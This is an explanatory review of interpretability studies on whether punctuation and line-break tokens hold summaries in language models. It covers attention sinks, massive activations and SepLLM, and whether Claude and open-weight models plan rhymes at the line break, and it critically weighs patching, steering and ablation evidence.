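| First tokens, every fourth token, last 256 tokens | 49.1% | 72.7% | 53.3% | 62.9% |

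The comparison with every fourth token provides the control that the deletion experiment lacks. On GSM8K, both versions keep about half the cache, but the version that keeps separators loses less than 1 point, while the version that keeps evenly spaced tokens loses 5. On MMLU the differences are small, and all three restrictions work fairly well.

Accuracy also seems to depend on which separators are kept, not only on how many tokens the cache holds. Reducing the list from nine kinds of separator to four lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 77.2% to 76.7%. Reducing it to two lowered accuracy to 70.7%, although the cache was almost the same size as with four (36.4% against 37.9%).

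The separators' contribution on GSM8K is less clear. The prompt contained eight worked examples before the actual problem. A problem and its solution take up only about a hundred tokens, so the most recent 256 tokens usually include both in full. The separators would then mostly supply information about the examples, such as the format of the reasoning, and not the numbers needed for the calculation.

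Chen and colleagues also ran a "needle in a haystack" test, which depends on specific content. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked each model to retrieve it. Unlike StreamingLLM, SepLLM could usually retrieve the sentence, even though it had discarded the keys and values of the words in it. This is more direct evidence that separators can hold the content of the text before them.

The researchers also trained small Pythia models with the restriction in place from the start. Those models had to pass distant information through separators or lose it, so their results show that a transformer can learn to compress text this way, but not that ordinary training leads to it.

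### Attention sinks and massive activations

Chen and colleagues got the idea for SepLLM from attention maps, in which Llama-3 attended more to separators than to nouns and verbs. They took this as a sign that the separators contained compressed information. Another possible explanation, from research on *attention sinks*, is that separators are tokens that receive a lot of attention but pass on little information.

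A head computes its attention weights from raw scores s_ij with the softmax function:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it must always attend to something. In a sentence without a city, a head that only detects city names still has to put its attention somewhere. It can do this harmlessly by attending to a token that contributes almost nothing or always contributes the same thing. The first token of the text often has this role, and it is the only token that every other token can attend to.

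Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few individual numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at one layer for a short text were this large. They always occurred in the same two dimensions of the vector, and only at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appeared suddenly in layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most of the model's attention went to those two tokens.

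Where these massive activations occur depends on the model:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT |
| First token, and the first period or line break | LLaMA2-7B |
| First token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

Massive activations are nearly the same for every text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages over 100 texts, the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B on five question-answering tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%. The exact values therefore carry no information that the model needs. They work as a *bias*, a constant that the network adds regardless of its input. The researchers suggest that models put the constant at periods because a period has little meaning to lose.

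We can write this as a division of the sum that an attention head computes. If C is the set of sink tokens, then

r_i = Σ_{j∈C} A_ij v_j + Σ_{j∉C} A_ij v_j

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the earlier finding that the first sum is nearly identical for all tokens i. The second sum is therefore the part that depends on the text. Sun and colleagues also trained models with extra keys and values that could provide this nearly constant first sum, and those models did not develop massive activations.

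Whether a period has this role can depend on how the text begins. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first period and not at the first word. If the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, which many systems add automatically, the massive activations occur at that token instead of at the period. Two experiments on the same model could therefore get different results at the same period because only one added the token.

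Researchers still disagree about why sinks exist. Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, doubt that they merely absorb excess attention. They added a trainable gate to each attention and MLP layer:

h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l(h_l) ⊙ o_l

Here o_l is the layer's output, and g_l scales each of its numbers by a factor between 0 and 1. Training penalised open gates, so a gate should stay open only where the output is useful. The gates were most open at the beginning-of-sequence token, which the researchers would not have expected if that token were redundant. They suggest the token may serve as a reference point for the start of a context, or keep attention from mixing the other tokens' vectors too much.

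A gate measures how much a layer needs to write at a token, not what later tokens read from it. A constant that the whole model depends on could also keep the gates open, so this result is compatible with a bias. It is also weak evidence about punctuation, which had high gate values in a sample problem, but only the beginning-of-sequence token clearly stood out in the average over three datasets.

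### When does heavy attention move information?

The amount that a token contributes depends on its attention weight and on its value vector. Suppose that "very", at the end of a story about John, attends to only two tokens. One is a period that works as a sink, and the other is the word "hates":

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Length of the value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
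| Period | 0.9 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| "hates" | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |

The period gets nine times as much attention, but "hates" contributes eleven times as much to the result. An attention map would show only the first column of numbers and suggest the opposite. The last column is *value-weighted attention*, A_ij‖v_j‖. If the period held a summary and had the value vector (3, 4), its value-weighted attention would be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, a hundred times as much as for the sink. (Some versions use ‖W_O v_j‖ instead of ‖v_j‖, because the head multiplies the result by W_O before adding it to the residual stream.)

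Value-weighted attention identifies a sink whose value vector is close to zero, but not one with a large constant value. A period that contributes (3, 4) in every text also scores 4.5, although it tells the model nothing about this particular text. To exclude that case, we can compare two texts and use the difference between their value vectors:

A_ij ‖v_j − v_j'‖

Let v_j be the period's value in the story where John hates parties, and v_j' its value in the story where he loves them. If both are (3, 4), the result is 0. If v_j is (3, 4) and v_j' is (3, −4), their difference has length 8 and the result is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

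Tigges and colleagues in effect made this comparison when they exchanged value vectors between opposite party stories. A constant bias stored at punctuation would be the same in both stories, so exchanging it could not have produced their results. Punctuation's share of the effect was largest in Mistral-7B, which is also one of the models with massive activations at punctuation. A model can evidently store sentiment at punctuation even when some of its punctuation marks are sinks.

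### What does damage prove?

Several of the experiments above remove something and measure how much worse the model performs. The removal also makes the model's inputs unlike its training data. A residual stream vector of all zeros does not normally occur at a period, and few texts run for 4,000 tokens without punctuation. The model may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks stored information.

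Massive activations provide the clearest example. Sun and colleagues changed just these few numbers in one layer of LLaMA2-7B in two ways. Perplexity, which they measured on text from Wikipedia, is lower when the model predicts the text better:

| Change to the massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy on question answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Replaced with their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
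| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |

The second-to-last row shows that the numbers lost at the first token and the first period contained nothing specific to the text. Both interventions remove the same information, but only zeroing also removes the constant. Seen alone, the last row might suggest that these two tokens hold most of the model's information about the text.

When Chen and colleagues dropped the first four tokens from the cache in a streaming version of SepLLM, perplexity after 20,000 tokens rose from 8.8 to 12.5. Under causal attention, those four tokens can't contain anything about the text after them, so dropping them can hardly have removed a summary of that text.

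Zeroing had even stranger effects in the logic puzzles. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark had a nonzero vector. It was low when the researchers zeroed only the periods and left everything else intact, although the model then had strictly more information. Accuracy fell as they gradually restored the other words, an effect they call "dilution". Whatever causes dilution, it means that a low score in such a test does not measure how much information is missing.

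The finding that periods are necessary in GPT-2's early layers is therefore weak evidence that they store anything there. The harm probably doesn't come from removing a large constant at the periods, because GPT-2 has massive activations only at its first token. But a vector of zeros is still abnormal and could disrupt the model by itself. The performance losses from deleting punctuation in LLM-Microscope are even weaker evidence, because the deletion also changes the text the model has to understand.

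Success under the same conditions is more informative. If a model still answers correctly after losing most of its vectors, the remaining ones must supply what it needs, however abnormal its state. The result for periods in layer 7 of GPT-2 is therefore evidence of storage. Accuracy remained high even though the test also zeroed the first token, where GPT-2's massive activations occur. SepLLM's accuracy on GSM8K and its retrieval of hidden sentences are evidence for the same reason. The comparison with every fourth token also makes it unlikely that any arbitrary set of tokens would work.

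Replacing a vector with one from another real text avoids most of the problem, since each vector on its own is one the model might produce. The experiment with Chicago and Toronto did this, and so did a second part of *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. The researchers took a text that begins "Dave is nice.", replaced the vector at its first period with one from a text that begins "Ben is purple.", and asked the model "Is Ben purple?". The text mentions only Dave, so a correct answer has to come from the period.

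In DeepSeek, the answers matched the inserted text in just over 20% of cases at most layers, but in about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. When the researchers exchanged the words of the first sentence instead of its period, the effect was strong in the earliest layers and dropped sharply by layer 4. These results suggest that information about the first sentence moves to its period over the first few layers. The short peak in DeepSeek could mean that information from the period has already reached later tokens by layer 5, so changing the period afterwards makes no difference.

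In Gemma, exchanging the period had almost no effect at any layer. The researchers suggest that the reason may be Gemma's longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) or its training by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The first explanation conflicts with the context windows they report, which are 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. The difference may also depend on the task, since Gemma models did use information at punctuation in the sentiment stories. Likewise, the largest LLaMA-2 model held information about a statement at the period when the statement was about cities but not when it was about Spanish words, which suggests that the period's role can change with the preceding text even within one model.

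## Does Claude choose its rhyme at the line break?

A model that writes one token at a time could produce a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could improvise, writing the second line up to its last word and only then looking for one that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could plan, choosing a word such as "rabbit" before starting the line and then writing toward it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so the text alone can't show which one the model used.

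A model that improvises might keep a record of the first line's sound at the line break, but it would not yet need features that stand for particular rhyme words. In a model that plans, such features would be active at the line break, and changing them would alter the next line's last word and some of the words before it. Maar and colleagues' definition of planning requires this effect on the earlier words.

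Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the couplet about the carrot, important parts of the computation took place at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit".

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers took Claude's most likely token at each step, which gave the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace the causes of "rabbit", removed the features and connections that had little influence, and grouped the rest by hand.

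In the main path of the resulting graph, features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features at the line break for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then activate a separate group of features at the last token before the rhyme. The researchers call this group *say "rabbit"*, and it raises the probability that the model outputs "rabbit".

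Both candidates are active at the line break, so Claude seems to have narrowed its options by then but not yet chosen one word. The graph also contains features that favour only part of a word, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab". Several sources therefore support the last word, and a model that improvised its rhymes could use some of them too.

The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the transcoder approximates the model and uninterpretable error terms make up the difference. To test the hypothesis, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in Claude itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

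### Changing the candidates

In the first tests, the researchers kept Claude's second line up to "starving" and measured the probability of different last words. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words or for the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the last word.

Suppression in this study is more drastic than ablation, which sets a feature to zero. The researchers set the feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, so a feature with a strength of 4 might end up at −8. If the last word then changes, we know that pushing against "rabbit" at the line break can change that word, but we don't know whether Claude would have written something else if the "rabbit" feature had simply been absent.

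The method also guarantees part of the result. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects in the earlier layers must agree with the graph. Only effects in later layers and on the output can contradict it. The researchers give the most weight to the output for this reason, and because anyone can see whether a word has changed.

To find where the plan has its effect, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests the same intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature found in a different poem. The intervention worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were already inactive at the other tokens, so suppressing them there could not be expected to do much. It is more informative that injecting "green" at those tokens also had no effect, even near the end of the line.

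That result fits the two groups of features in the graph. The *say "rabbit"* group at the end of the line directly makes Claude write "rabbit" next. A feature for a planned word acts only through later tokens that attend to it, and in this couplet they attend to it at the line break. Sentiment in Pythia was spread more widely, since the model could still classify most reviews after Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment at the commas.

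The sweep covers only one couplet and one injected word, and it measures where an artificial plan takes effect. Information that normally contributes to "rabbit" could also reach the end of the line by other routes, such as directly from "grab".

### Does the planned word affect the rest of the line?

Even an improvising model might store candidate rhymes at the line break and not use them until the last word. To rule this out, the researchers drew a second graph for the causes of "like", a word in the middle of the line.

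The "rabbit" features at the line break were also part of this graph, and they activated a group of comparison features that are normally active before phrases such as "like a". Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as working backwards from the goal, since a comparison is one way to end a line with an animal. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude replaced the comparison with a transition that suited "habit".

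This is the study's strongest evidence for planning, because the word that changed comes several tokens before the rhyme. It also makes the breadcrumbs explanation less likely. A "rabbit" feature at the line break would be odd if it were there to predict "His", and there is no obvious reason for it to favour a comparison unless it is connected to how the line will end.

The researchers then let Claude rewrite the whole second line after each intervention. They drew 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word occurred. Claude often restructured the line to end in the new word, instead of keeping the old line and changing only its ending.

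They also tried this on other poems. They injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. These are some of the examples that they list as successes:

| First line | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
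| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

None of these lines rhymes with the first line. Without the injection, Claude ended them in "night", "all", "might" and "flawed", which rhyme with it exactly or nearly. The injected word evidently overrode the rhyme, so this experiment tests whether the line break can control the ending, not how Claude finds a rhyme.

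Some lines lead up to their last word better than others. Pages that "hop and bounce" lead up to a rabbit, whereas the line about a bot that is "helpful and green" seems to have an unrelated word added at the end. Counting last words treats both as equally successful. The line about the timid hare doesn't contain the injected word, which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word "rabbit", but also makes it unclear how strictly the researchers counted.

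If each poem received both words, 70% is 35 of 50 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%.

### Planned words in only half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for the word Claude is planning, so it cannot detect the plan, or that Claude may not always plan.

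The injection experiment gives a hint about the poems without such features. If half of the 25 random poems also lacked them, successes in the other half could account for at most 50% of all attempts, so at least another 20% must have succeeded in poems without the features. In those poems, either the transcoder missed a plan that Claude had made, or Claude can follow an inserted plan without having made its own. Ma and Rui worried about the second possibility.

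The evidence for planning in the carrot couplet is good, but the study doesn't establish how typical that couplet is, even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call existence proofs.

### Claude Opus 4.6: from "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on a newer and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same couplet and a different method. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* takes in a vector h and writes a description z of it in ordinary English. The *activation reconstructor* tries to reproduce the vector from that description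 alone. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts, then trained them together to reduce the squared error ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstructed vector. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average vector.

At the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer produced several paragraphs about a humorous children's poem. Nearly all mentioned a rabbit, and they included possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit".

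The description by itself is weak evidence of a plan. The training does not reward statements for being true, and many of the details were wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the verbalizer's output attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text, which does not contain it. The description also listed "rabbit" as the last token before the line break, although the first line ends in "it", so it presented a word that Claude might write later as one already in the text.

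The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer a rabbit from a poem about a carrot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could make inferences that go beyond what the vector contains. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking them with other methods.

Their check was to edit the description and see whether Claude's rhyme changed accordingly. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. The difference between these vectors gave them a direction for steering:

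Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

h' = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

They added this direction only at the line break and only at the layer they had trained the autoencoder on. The factor α sets the length of the added vector relative to the original, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long.

One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At α = 0.5 and above, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. But the researchers write that steering succeeded only about half the time. In an appendix, they say that fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house" because some partly broke down, such as one that continued with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The paper does not explain how the two figures relate, and its text does not give the number of samples for either.

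Part of the effect could also come from a general preference for the word "mouse". The edited description contained the word, so the steering direction may make it more likely wherever a noun fits, and in this line a noun fits best at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem, and another of their experiments avoids it. In that experiment, the user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description led to more odd numbers, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The researchers also compared that result with steering along a random direction, a control they do not report for the rhyme experiment.

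### Why did the edit fail half the time?

The researchers give three possible reasons. The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one they steered, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may not have reproduced it accurately.

A second intervention, which helps to compare these reasons, replaced the whole vector at the line break instead of adding a direction to it. The replacement was the reconstruction from the edited description, scaled to the original vector's length. This did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse", but only with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

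This favours the explanation that the intervention was at the wrong layer. In their main comparison of models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the network. By then, tokens in the second line have already received information from the line break in all the earlier layers. If that information included the word "rabbit", replacing the vector at a later layer cannot remove it. However, both the model and the layer differ in this comparison, so Opus may also handle rhymes differently from Haiku.

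Adding a direction worked some of the time when replacing the entire vector did not, possibly because adding the direction changes the vector more. Suppose the original vector has a length of 10 and the reconstructions for "rabbit" and "mouse" differ by a vector of length 1. Replacing the vector then moves it by about 1 toward "mouse". Adding the direction ignores the natural length of the difference, and at α = 0.5 it moves the vector by 5. The successes may therefore depend on a change much larger than any difference that occurs in ordinary use.

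The plan may be spread over several tokens, which matters most for judging the role of the line break. In Haiku, the sweep over all tokens found an effect only at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no such sweep for Opus. Their result confirms that a change at the line break can alter the rhyme in a newer model, but it doesn't show that the line break is the only or most important place where a change can do this.

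### Claude Sonnet 4.5: from "fight" to "light"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, included a rhyme in a broader study of how Claude represents words it might use later. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary at each layer. They found these directions by measuring how small changes to a vector affect the model's present and later outputs, and averaging the results over a thousand texts. If the vector at some token has a large component along the direction for "fight", the model is in a state that tends to lead to that word, now or later.

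The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens indicated "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the components for "fight" and "light" and left the rest of each vector unchanged. For example, a vector with 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would now have 1 unit of "fight" and 5 of "light". After the swap, Claude ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

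This test is in one respect more natural than "green" or "mouse", because "light" rhymes with "night" and Claude could well have chosen it unaided. The change from "coming" to "morning" also comes before the rhyme, as planning requires. But "morning" and "light" occur together so often that a simple association between them might explain the change. The comparison in the carrot couplet has no such obvious link to rabbits.

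However, the experiment doesn't test the line break on its own, because Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the two components at every token, including those in the second line. The result would have been the same whether Claude took "light" from the line break, from "Prepared" or from the token just before "morning".

A comparison of methods in the paper's appendix suggests that information about the rhyme may be present even before the line break. The researchers used poetry prompts with known rhyme words and looked for those words in the vector at one token per prompt, just before the line break. The Jacobian lens recovered more of the planned words there than two older methods did, one of which found almost none. Decoding the words doesn't show whether Claude uses the information from that position.

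Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest directions of this kind at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5's sonnets then scored well below those of an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This is consistent with planned rhymes playing a role, but the intervention also removed other information, such as the topic of the poem, and the researchers did not measure the effect on the rhymes separately.

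### What can outsiders check?

The three studies used different tools on three different Claude models, so the result is less likely to come from a fault in any one tool. But the studies are not independent. All three come from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they share several authors, including Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson. Two of the studies use the same couplet.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the main experiments, because they would need the models' weights to read or replace the vector at the line break, and the company has not released them. The transcoder with 30 million features is not public either, so outsiders cannot search it for planned words in the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found none. They can inspect the published graphs and ask Claude to complete the same couplet, but both hypotheses predict a second line that ends in "rabbit". Claude may also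 behave differently outside the company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they could not reproduce their experiment with even and odd numbers through Claude's public interface.

Researchers can use some of the same tools to look for planned rhymes in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic released its code for training natural language autoencoders and a number of trained ones for open models, and Gurnee and colleagues published their code and prompts for the Jacobian lens. Maar and colleagues, who call the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku a "qualitative study", have proposed simpler tests for open models that need neither a transcoder nor an autoencoder.

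## Do open-weight models use the rhyme information they hold at the line break?

Most open-weight models don't seem to use the rhyme information they hold at the line break. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and could read the coming rhyme from the newline token in the largest model of each family. But when they replaced the vector at that token, the rhyme changed reliably in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with a different method and found a strong effect at the newline in Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma-2-9B, but little in the rest.

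Such experiments are cheap to repeat. In a report on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, Jim Maar put the computing cost of his team's experiments at $600 to $800.

### Reading the rhyme with a probe

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write rhyming couplets and kept only the first lines, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". They prompted each model with a request for a rhyming couplet and one of these first lines. The model then wrote its own second line, which might be "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They used the probe to predict the last word of that line, here "night", from the vector at a single position and layer.

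A good score would mean little if a model's vectors always contained information about text that far ahead, so Ma and Rui ran a control. They trained probes on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at k = 8 the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyme word comes eight tokens after the newline on average, and the probes at the newline predicted it far better than the Pile probes did at k = 8.

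The control rules out general foresight, but the probe may simply have memorized common rhyme pairs. A probe trained on a thousand couplets can learn that "fright" often goes with "night". It could then predict "night" from a copy of "fright" at the newline, before the model has computed any rhyme.

Ma and Rui also compared accuracy at the newline with accuracy at the next token, the first of the second line, using the layer in each model where the difference was largest. In Gemma-3, this gap rises from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap is clearly above zero only in the largest models, and the confidence intervals for models of up to 8 billion parameters include zero. Choosing the layer with the largest gap makes every gap look somewhat larger than it is, but it wouldn't easily produce such a steady rise in Gemma-3.

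### Replacing the vector at the line break

For the patching test, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word: doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. The two words in a pair mean nearly the same thing, so a change of rhyme should come from their sound. They ran a model on the line ending in "fright", replaced the vector at one position and layer with the one from the "fear" line, and counted how many second lines now rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear". For each layer and position, they sampled 20 second lines per pair, or 100 in total.

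In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline vector at layer 33 redirected 63% of the lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the newline vector redirected almost no lines at any layer, while replacing the vector at the last word worked well throughout. The Qwen result agrees with *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which finds that Qwen3 models do little planning in couplets.

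Ma and Rui also replaced the vectors in all layers at once. This table shows how often the second line then took the other rhyme:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
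| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

The 7% for the smallest Qwen model probably consists of chance rhymes, since replacing the rhyme word itself had even less effect there.

Gemma-3-27B also differs from the other models in where it holds the rhyme information at different layers. In its early layers, replacing the vector at "fright" changes the rhyme, while replacing the one at the newline doesn't. Around layer 30, the effect at "fright" drops sharply and the effect at the newline rises. Ma and Rui call this shift a *handoff*. Before layer 30, the sound has not yet been copied to the newline, so a change at "fright" still reaches it. In later layers, the model uses the copy at the newline to write the second line, so a change at "fright" has little effect.

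Replacing the vector at the comma between "fright" and the newline had almost no effect in any layer. This model therefore doesn't seem to pass the rhyme information through the comma, even though commas held summaries in the sentiment stories.

The experiment used only five prompt pairs, and their success rates at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%, so a different set of pairs could easily have given a different average. The prompts also supply the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment can't show whether the newline affects how the model would begin that line.

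A larger steering experiment supports the contrast between the models. It used 100 first lines from each of ten rhyme families (groups of words that rhyme with each other) to compute the directions. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering had no clear effect at the newline but worked at the last word. The finding that only Gemma responds at the newline therefore doesn't depend on the five pairs, although the 63% figure does.

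### Five heads that bring the sound to the newline

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that perform the handoff. Replacing the heads' outputs at the newline one at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much of their attention at the newline went to the last word. Three heads (30.4, 28.14 and 28.15) put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word.

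Next, they used path patching to isolate the route from the last word through these heads to the newline. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the vector at the last word replaced, and saved what the selected heads wrote at the newline. In a second run on the unchanged prompt, they inserted only those saved outputs. With the five highest-ranked heads, 57% of the lines used the new rhyme. Replacing the entire vector at the best layer had given 63%, so the five heads recover about 90% of that effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

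The 90% doesn't measure how much of the rhyme information these heads carry. In a simpler version of the test, replacing three heads had almost no effect, while replacing five redirected 46% of the lines, so the heads evidently don't each contribute a fixed amount. A line either takes the new rhyme or doesn't, so an effect that is slightly too weak may not show up at all. Path patching also became less effective as more heads were added, falling from 47% with ten heads to 32% with fifteen.

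### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues separate planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, a model represents a later word at an earlier position, and in *backward planning*, it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

To test both parts, they took 105 first lines from each of ten rhyme families and used 85 to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from a line that ends in "brick" towards rhymes with "pain", they multiplied the difference between the two families' mean vectors by 1.5. They added the result at one token in one layer and let the model write the second line. The models came from the Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They tested most models both as base models and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

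Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them. It usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering. Exceptions included the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhyme poorly even without steering. The researchers chose the layer and position with the strongest effect for these comparisons, so the rates are best-case results.

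Changing the rhyme at the last word does not by itself show planning. Adding the vector at "brick" may simply make the rest of the network process the word as if it sounded like "pain". An improvising model would then also choose a rhyme with "pain" when it reached the end of the second line. The test for planning is whether the words before the rhyme change too.

One test for this is *regeneration*. After the line about the brick house, Gemma might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete the second line. If it produces a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must lead up to such a word. All the models scored above chance, and lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led up to the old one.

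A weakness of regeneration, though, is that an improvising model could keep writing until a rhyming word happened to fit, then end the line there. The words before the rhyme would suit it even though the model hadn't chosen them for that purpose.

A more direct test compares the model's predictions with and without steering at every token of the second line. The researchers count the positions where the most likely next token differs, and those where the two probability distributions p and q differ strongly, with

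D = Σ p log(p/q) > 1

In one example, steering Gemma-3-27B from rhymes with "see" to rhymes with "night" changed the most likely token after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". This change came long before any rhyme was due. Such differences were more common in larger and instruction-tuned models.

The two studies seem to disagree because Maar and colleagues count any position at the end of the first line, including the rhyme word, and not just the newline. On that basis, they call implicit planning "universal" and report it in models with only 1 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui find a causally active site at the newline in a single model. The studies agree about the newline itself, except that Maar and colleagues add Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

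Size does not easily explain the handoff, because Gemma-2-9B responds at the newline while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. The tokenizer isn't a good explanation either. Qwen and Llama merge a comma with the line break that follows it, but the first lines that Maar and colleagues print end without a comma, so the newline should be a separate token in every family. Steering at the newline still had little effect in Qwen and Llama. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

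### Does Gemma use its own information at the newline?

Patching and steering can't settle whether a model uses the rhyme information it holds at the line break, because they insert information from elsewhere. In another experiment on Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues instead stopped later tokens from attending to the last word, the newline, or both.

With both the last word and the newline blocked, Gemma could no longer rhyme well. With only one of them blocked, it still rhymed and scored well on regeneration, although the highest scores required access to both. The second line can therefore get the sound from either one, but the newline can supply it only if the newline itself can still attend to the last word.

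In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers looked at the other end of the route, where the second line picks up the rhyme. They steered at the newline and found two heads, 30.3 and 31.15, that read from the steered direction. They then replaced only the outputs of these heads with their values under steering, and measured how far the logit difference between the old and the new continuation moved. For the brick couplet, it was −2.60 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads replaced:

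(4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60) = 89%

In three other couplets, the share was 59%, 66% and 93%. In the one with 66%, the model still slightly preferred its original continuation.

The two heads attend to the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they influence the output mainly at a few positions near the end of that line. Later MLP layers turn what the heads copy into specific words. Four couplets are too few to show how general this is, and the researchers don't know whether other models have such specialised heads.

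### A sound or a particular word?

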